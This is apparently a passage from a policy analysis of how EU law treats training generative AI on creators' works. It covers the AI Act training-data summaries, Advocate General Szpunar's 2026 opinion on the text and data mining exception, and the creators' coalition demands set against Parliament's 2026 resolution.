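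Individual creators are especially likely to fall below the cut-off, because a musician's personal site with a dozen recordings has far less to scrape than a broadcaster's. The developer should make its list representative across text, images, sound and video, which may bring in some music sites, but probably not many this small. If the musician's work is also on a large platform that makes the list, she learns that the developer scraped the platform, but not whether it took her recordings, because the template doesn't require developers to name individual works.

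The list also leaves out domains that the developer obtained through someone else's dataset. If the developer took a creator's pages from Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web, it names the archive and lists no domains from it. The creator can search the archive for her site, which tells her more than the domain list would. But developers usually filter such archives heavily before training and only have to describe their general approach to selecting from them, so finding her site there doesn't show that the developer trained on it.

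The February signatories had warned that the template could make it impossible to tell whether developers had lawful access to what they used. The warning was right for owners of small websites, but it was too strong as a general claim, because a list of 100,000 domains would expose a developer that relied heavily on a pirate site.

### Ingredients and recipes

The Commission gives two reasons for not requiring more detail. The first is that the Act requires a "summary" that is comprehensive but not technically detailed, and the Commission thinks listing individual works would go beyond that. This is a good reason not to require every song title, but a weaker reason not to require every domain, since a longer list of domains is no more technical than a short one.

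The second reason is trade secrecy. The Commission wanted to protect sensitive information about developers' sources and how they select data and train their models. The creators replied, in a letter to Parliament in June 2025, that a list of ingredients is not the recipe. A rival that knew which websites a developer had scraped would still not know how the developer filtered the pages, in what proportions it mixed them or how it trained the model.

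The Commission accepts part of this distinction. The template requires developers to disclose the main ingredients of their training data but not the exact mix. A developer can respond that choosing the ingredients is itself expensive. It may have tested thousands of sources to find which ones improve a model, and a complete list would give its competitors the result. That concern is reasonable for private datasets and unusual collections, but it is hard to take seriously for a composer's public website, which any competitor's crawler can find.

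The Commission also recommends that developers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped and used content from a particular domain. This would answer the composer's question without a full public list, and it would reveal almost nothing to competitors. It should also take little extra work, since a developer must already rank all its domains to list the top 10% and can look hers up in the same records. But the mechanism is voluntary, and developers have little reason to disclose information that could lead to a lawsuit. Making it compulsory would have addressed much of the coalition's complaint.

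### Who signed, and what they have published

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 companies as full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show another way that it meets the copyright duties. Meta is not on the list.

The list also includes Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, but not the music generators Suno and Udio. Companies that make only music generators may not need to sign anything, because the Commission's rule of thumb for a general-purpose model covers those that generate language, images or video. Their models may fall outside the GPAI rules altogether, which could matter more to composers and session musicians than the wording of any measure in the code.

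Signing the code did not lead to prompt disclosure. In January 2026, more than five months after the duty began to apply to new models, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for completed summaries for *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI, although many major providers had released updated models since the template came out. Google and OpenAI had told the news site Euractiv they were working to understand the requirements.

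The researchers did find four summaries, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image-generation company Bria AI. They also found a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model. Each of the five could score up to 242 points for how complete the information was and how easily people could use it. The Swiss summary did best, with an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Microsoft's document got a D and an F. In it, Microsoft answered a question about the use of public data by saying that it follows the laws on personal information.

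These grades measure how well developers completed the template, not whether a creator can find her work. Bria earned a B+ and an A with a fairly short summary because it reported training only on licensed data, and the template asks for little detail about licensed data. This seems fair, since the rightsholders already know about the licence, but an illustrator whose picture agency granted the licence may not know, and the summary doesn't have to name the agency.

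### Enforcement since August 2026

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Virkkunen said the requests covered copyright, safety and cybersecurity, but she did not name the companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler found the Office "very cooperative" before August but writes that it now expects providers to have their documents ready. The Office has also opened channels for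 complaints and whistleblowers, and an employee who knows what is in a training set could help the coalition more than the template.

Investigations by the AI Office may take years. Draft rules described in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) would let any of six investigative steps restart the five-year period in which the Office can impose a fine, up to a limit of ten years.

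Even strict enforcement would leave much of the composer's problem unsolved. The Office can order a developer to correct an incomplete summary, but the Commission's notice says that it will not check whether a developer used a particular work. If her website ranks 150,000th, an accurate summary will still leave it out. She would have to take the developer to court to find out more, and the court might decide that the copying was legal.

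## Does EU law already let developers train on creators' work, and what does the coalition want instead?

EU law probably already lets developers train on creators' work, provided that they had lawful access to it and nobody had validly opted out. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the Court of Justice, reached that conclusion in November 2026, but the Court, which has the final say on EU law, has not ruled. The coalition disagrees and wants the law changed so that developers must ask creators first, pay them for both training and output, and disprove copying when they have not disclosed what they used.

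The coalition made its legal case in the joint statement of April 2024 and more fully in ECSA's *Protecting the rights of creators and artists*, a letter of 19 June 2025 to Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee. UNI MEI signed both. The coalition argues that lawmakers did not write the text and data mining (TDM) exception in Article 4 of the CDSM Directive with generative AI in mind, that courts must read exceptions narrowly, and that such a broad exception would break international copyright rules. It adds that the opt-out meant to protect creators doesn't work.

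### The first case to reach the Court

Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, sued Google over its chatbot Gemini. It alleged that Google had trained Gemini's language models on the sites' articles and reproduced the articles in answers to users. A Budapest court sent the Court of Justice four questions, two about training and two about the answers (case C-250/25).

Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the training questions, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He found no evidence that Google had trained on these articles. Like Company also relied on a press publishers' right that covers only online use, and he did not regard training as online use. For completeness, he added that the TDM exception generally permits training on protected works.

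That is a setback for the coalition, but an Advocate General's opinion does not bind the Court. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, also warned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional. If the judges follow his advice not to answer those questions, the coalition can keep saying that the Court has never decided the point.

Szpunar also set conditions, according to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026). Developers may not take works from obviously illegal sources or get around technical barriers, and they must obey machine-readable opt-outs. He accepted robots.txt as a valid way to opt out, and thought that even a sentence in a site's terms of use might be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it.

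He was more favourable to publishers on Gemini's answers. A chatbot may infringe their right if it retrieves an article and reuses its wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Reporting the article's facts is allowed.

### Does a 2019 exception cover generative AI?

The coalition is right that the directive does not mention generative AI. But lawmakers defined text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information, such as patterns. Training a language model seems to fit this definition, because the software analyses text to find statistical patterns.

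The April 2024 statement, which ECSA published, stresses that developers copy works to generate competing content. A composer could reasonably say that a new song is not "information" about her songs, but training comes first and does produce information about patterns in music, even if the developer later uses that information to make songs.

The AI Act's reference to the opt-out also counts against the coalition. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* cites recital 105 of the Act, under which developers need permission to mine works whose owners have opted out. A recital in one law cannot amend another, but this one is good evidence of how lawmakers understood the exception in 2024.

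Independent scholars mostly agree with the Commission on this point. The European Copyright Society's *Copyright and Generative AI* (2025) concludes that the exception applies to developing generative models, though not necessarily to every stage. But the coalition's June letter cites support from several member states, which thought AI training went beyond the exception, and from a study presented to the Legal Affairs Committee that month, which found that the exceptions had been misread.

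The rule that exceptions are read narrowly does little to help creators challenge training itself, because the word "any" in the definition leaves little doubt that training is covered. The rule helps more with other uses. The European Copyright Society points out that the exception permits only copying and extraction, not the generation of outputs. If a music generator reproduces a composer's song, she may therefore have a claim even if Article 4 permits the training.

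### The three-step test

The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, limits the exceptions that countries may make, and EU law repeats the limits. An exception must:

1. apply only in certain special cases;
2. not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work;
3. not unreasonably prejudice the legitimate interests of the rightsholder.

An exception must pass every one of these steps. The coalition finds it "hard to conceive" that training could pass. Szpunar considered each step and concluded that the test did not require a narrower reading of the TDM exception.

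On the first step, the coalition's best argument is that developers copy almost everything they can reach, and a use that covers most of the internet is hard to call a special case. But Article 4 permits copying only for one defined purpose, from lawful sources, and where the rightsholder has not objected.

The main disagreement is over the second step. Normal exploitation means the usual ways of earning money from a work. Suppose a composer sells background music to broadcasters. A developer trains a music generator on her recordings, and a broadcaster starts using the generator instead of buying from her. She loses those sales, as well as the fee the developer might have paid for a training licence.

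The coalition's main argument is that creators lose sales. The European Copyright Society considers lost sales legally irrelevant to Article 4, because the exception covers copying for training, not what the developer sells afterwards. Other scholars disagree. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law*, an analysis of the Like Company case, treats outputs that replace the original works as relevant to the test. The society's distinction is legally neat but economically artificial, since the developer copies the composer's music to build the product that competes with her.

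The lost licence fee is harder to dismiss, and the society accepts that it might count. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, examined the market claims in Szpunar's opinion. Szpunar accepted that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce its revenue, yet he found no conflict with normal exploitation. The opt-out might justify that finding, since a composer who wants to sell licences can reserve her rights and then negotiate, but only if she can use the opt-out in practice.

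The third step allows some harm, provided it is not unreasonable. The coalition says the broad reading serves no public policy objective and benefits only AI companies. This goes too far, because the Commission says lawmakers created the exceptions to support research and innovation. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a Meta-funded policy brief, defends the opt-out as a compromise that spares developers from licensing every item while letting rightsholders keep control. It also acknowledges that easier access to data leaves data owners with smaller direct benefits. Those owners get no payment under Article 4, so whether the harm is reasonable also depends heavily on the opt-out.

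### An opt-out that many creators can't use

The coalition's case is most convincing here, because a creator often can't find out whether a developer respected her opt-out. According to KIberblick, Szpunar's answer is the training-data summary that the AI Act requires. But that summary doesn't list individual works, and it can leave out a small website.

Another problem is whether an opt-out can apply to works that a developer has already scraped. The June letter raises this question, and the European Copyright Society also lists it as unresolved. If the copying was lawful when it happened, a later opt-out probably doesn't make it unlawful. It is less clear whether the developer may keep the copies and train a new model on them after the creator opts out.

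A creator who has transferred her rights may have none left to reserve. The society wants the law to specify who is entitled to opt out, and notes that collecting societies and publishers increasingly announce blanket reservations. Opting out can also have drawbacks. Szpunar, whom Schrepel quotes, observed that blocking crawlers may affect how a site appears in search engines. Szpunar therefore refused to treat leaving a site unblocked as consent to its use by chatbots.

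The protection on which the Article 4 exception depends is unavailable to many of the people it is supposed to protect. This is a good reason to change the law, but it doesn't prove that Article 4 excludes AI training.

### What Soulier and Doke decided

The June letter also relies on *Soulier and Doke*, a 2016 judgment of the Court of Justice. According to the coalition, the Court found that a general opt-out can't replace consent, and that making creators take a formal step to keep their rights violates the Berne Convention.

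The case concerned a French scheme that let a collecting society license the digital publication of an out-of-print book unless its author objected within six months of the book's entry in a public database. The Court held that EU law did not allow the scheme, largely because it did not ensure that authors were actually informed. The TDM opt-out raises much the same problem, since a screenwriter may never have heard of it.

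But the French scheme did not fall under any exception in EU copyright law, whereas Article 4 is such an exception. The judgment therefore does little to settle whether EU lawmakers may create an exception with an opt-out. The argument about formalities has a similar weakness. If lawmakers may create an exception that gives creators no say, they can presumably also create one that lets creators refuse.

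### Consent, payment and a presumption of use

The coalition wants to replace the opt-out with an opt-in, under which developers would need "prior explicit and informed authorisation" from authors and performers to train on their work. The screenwriter would no longer need to know about robots.txt, and it wouldn't matter which site hosted her script.

The coalition also wants licences to pay for both the input and the output of models. The input fee would cover the use of a work in training. Output payments would continue as the model generates content, but it is hard to tell whose work a particular generated song draws on. FERA's *Joint letter to Members of the European Parliament*, dated 23 July 2024 in CIAM's *Joint letter to Members of the European Parliament* (2024), adds that such payments must not normalise the replacement of human work.

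Payments for training may be small. If a developer paid €20 million for a catalogue of ten million songs, each song would earn €2 before the record company took its share. The European Copyright Society expects that payments might be "rather minimal" for individuals, and suggests considering collective payment or contributions to cultural funds. Only a fund could easily benefit EURO-MEI's technicians, who have no rights to license.

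The third demand is a legal presumption that developers used protected works, similar to the one that publishers and record companies sought in 2023. This would shift the burden of proof to developers, which is fair because they hold the records. Biga's brief counts such a presumption among the major barriers to data access that the current system avoids. The presumption would encourage lawsuits, although a developer with good records could defend itself.

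A presumption would achieve much less without the opt-in. Even if the court presumed that the developer had copied the composer's song, the TDM exception could still make the copying lawful if nobody had opted out. The presumption would then mainly help people who had reserved their rights and suspected that a developer had ignored them.

### Who may consent, and who is paid?

Creators and companies agree that developers should ask permission, but they may disagree about whom developers should ask. The coalition rejects consent given on a creator's behalf unless the creator has "expressly and knowingly" transferred the right to give it. It argues that contracts signed before generative AI were not designed for this use.

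Suppose a translator's old contract gives her publisher all digital rights in a novel, and a developer offers to pay the publisher to train on its catalogue. The publisher wants to accept and believes the contract allows it to, but the translator wants to refuse because she may lose her next job to the resulting system. An opt-in gives her no protection if the publisher decides alone. But if every translator had a veto, the publisher might be unable to license its whole catalogue, and the developer would face far more negotiations.

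These conflicts already affect contracts. The European Copyright Society reports that publishers, producers and collecting societies are offering creators new terms and competing for the right to license creators' work for AI training.

One possible solution is to separate consent from payment. Belgium gives authors and performers a right to be paid directly by streaming and content-sharing services, even after they have transferred their exclusive rights to a producer. They can't waive or sell this right. Major record companies and technology companies are both contesting the law, through subsidiaries of Sony Music, Universal Music, Warner Music, Google, Meta and Spotify.

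The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026) reports that Szpunar accepted such a right in principle on 19 November but objected to some of its detailed rules. The case is not about AI training, but a similar right could guarantee the translator a share of the developer's money, though it would not let her refuse to have her work used for training.

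### What Parliament adopted

The July 2024 letter asked newly elected members of Parliament to question whether the text and data mining (TDM) exception applied to generative AI. A year later, Axel Voss MEP drafted Parliament's report on copyright and AI, and the coalition "warmly welcomed" his draft. On 7 October 2025, thirteen organisations including UNI MEI sent the committee detailed voting advice titled *Ensuring the protection of the rights of creators and artists* (ECSA, 2025). It supported amendments on transparency, payment and a presumption of use, and opposed any new exception for generative AI.

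The table compares the coalition's demands with *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, the resolution the European Parliament adopted on 10 March 2026 by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions.

| Demand | Parliament's resolution | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Question whether Article 4 covers AI training | Notes "ambiguities", asks for swift clarification and recalls the three-step test | Partly met |
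| No new exception for generative AI | Proposes none | Met |
| Prior consent for training | Rightsholders must be able to exclude their works; express consent for uses beyond training, such as retrieval by chatbots | Mostly not met |
| Payment for training and output | Fair payment for use by models, possibly including past use; possible compensation for news outlets that lose traffic | Met for training, little on output |
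| Disclosure of all protected works | An itemised list of works, with a trusted body such as the EU's intellectual property office as intermediary | Largely met |
| Presumption of use | A presumption that developers can rebut, if they have not met the transparency duties; developers who lose in court pay the costs | Largely met |
| Creators' own consent after transferring rights | Refers mostly to "rights holders" in general | Not settled |

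The coalition did much better here than in the AI Act, particularly on disclosure and the presumption. On consent, Parliament kept the opt-out approach and proposed a central register of exclusions to make it work better. It also suggested that collective management could be presumed for AI uses of news content, with a right to license individually instead. An organisation could then license a journalist's articles if she did nothing, which is hard to reconcile with the coalition's demand for explicit consent.

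Parliament also rejected a global licence that would let developers train on creators' work for a flat-rate payment. This protects rightsholders' freedom to negotiate, but a composer with little bargaining power might have preferred a guaranteed fee.

### The Commission's reply

The resolution has no legal force, and only the European Commission can propose the legislation it calls for. The Commission replied that it was reviewing the CDSM Directive, including the effects of the TDM exceptions, and would consider changes to copyright law. It promised to explore how to make licences easier to conclude and strengthen rightsholders' position in enforcement. It did not commit to an opt-in or a presumption of use, and it defended the existing training-data template rather than offering an itemised list.

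Its most concrete idea was a register of opt-outs based on digital fingerprints, which identify a work from its content. A composer could register a song once, and developers could then recognise copies of it on any website. This would fix one of the worst flaws of robots.txt, but the composer would still have to know about the register and have the right to use it. The Commission said the scheme must not circumvent the Berne Convention, so the coalition's argument about formalities could still influence the register's design.

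The Commission's consultation on the review ran from 29 September to 3 November 2026. Szpunar published his opinion on the last day, so most respondents would have answered without knowing that he thought the exception covered training.
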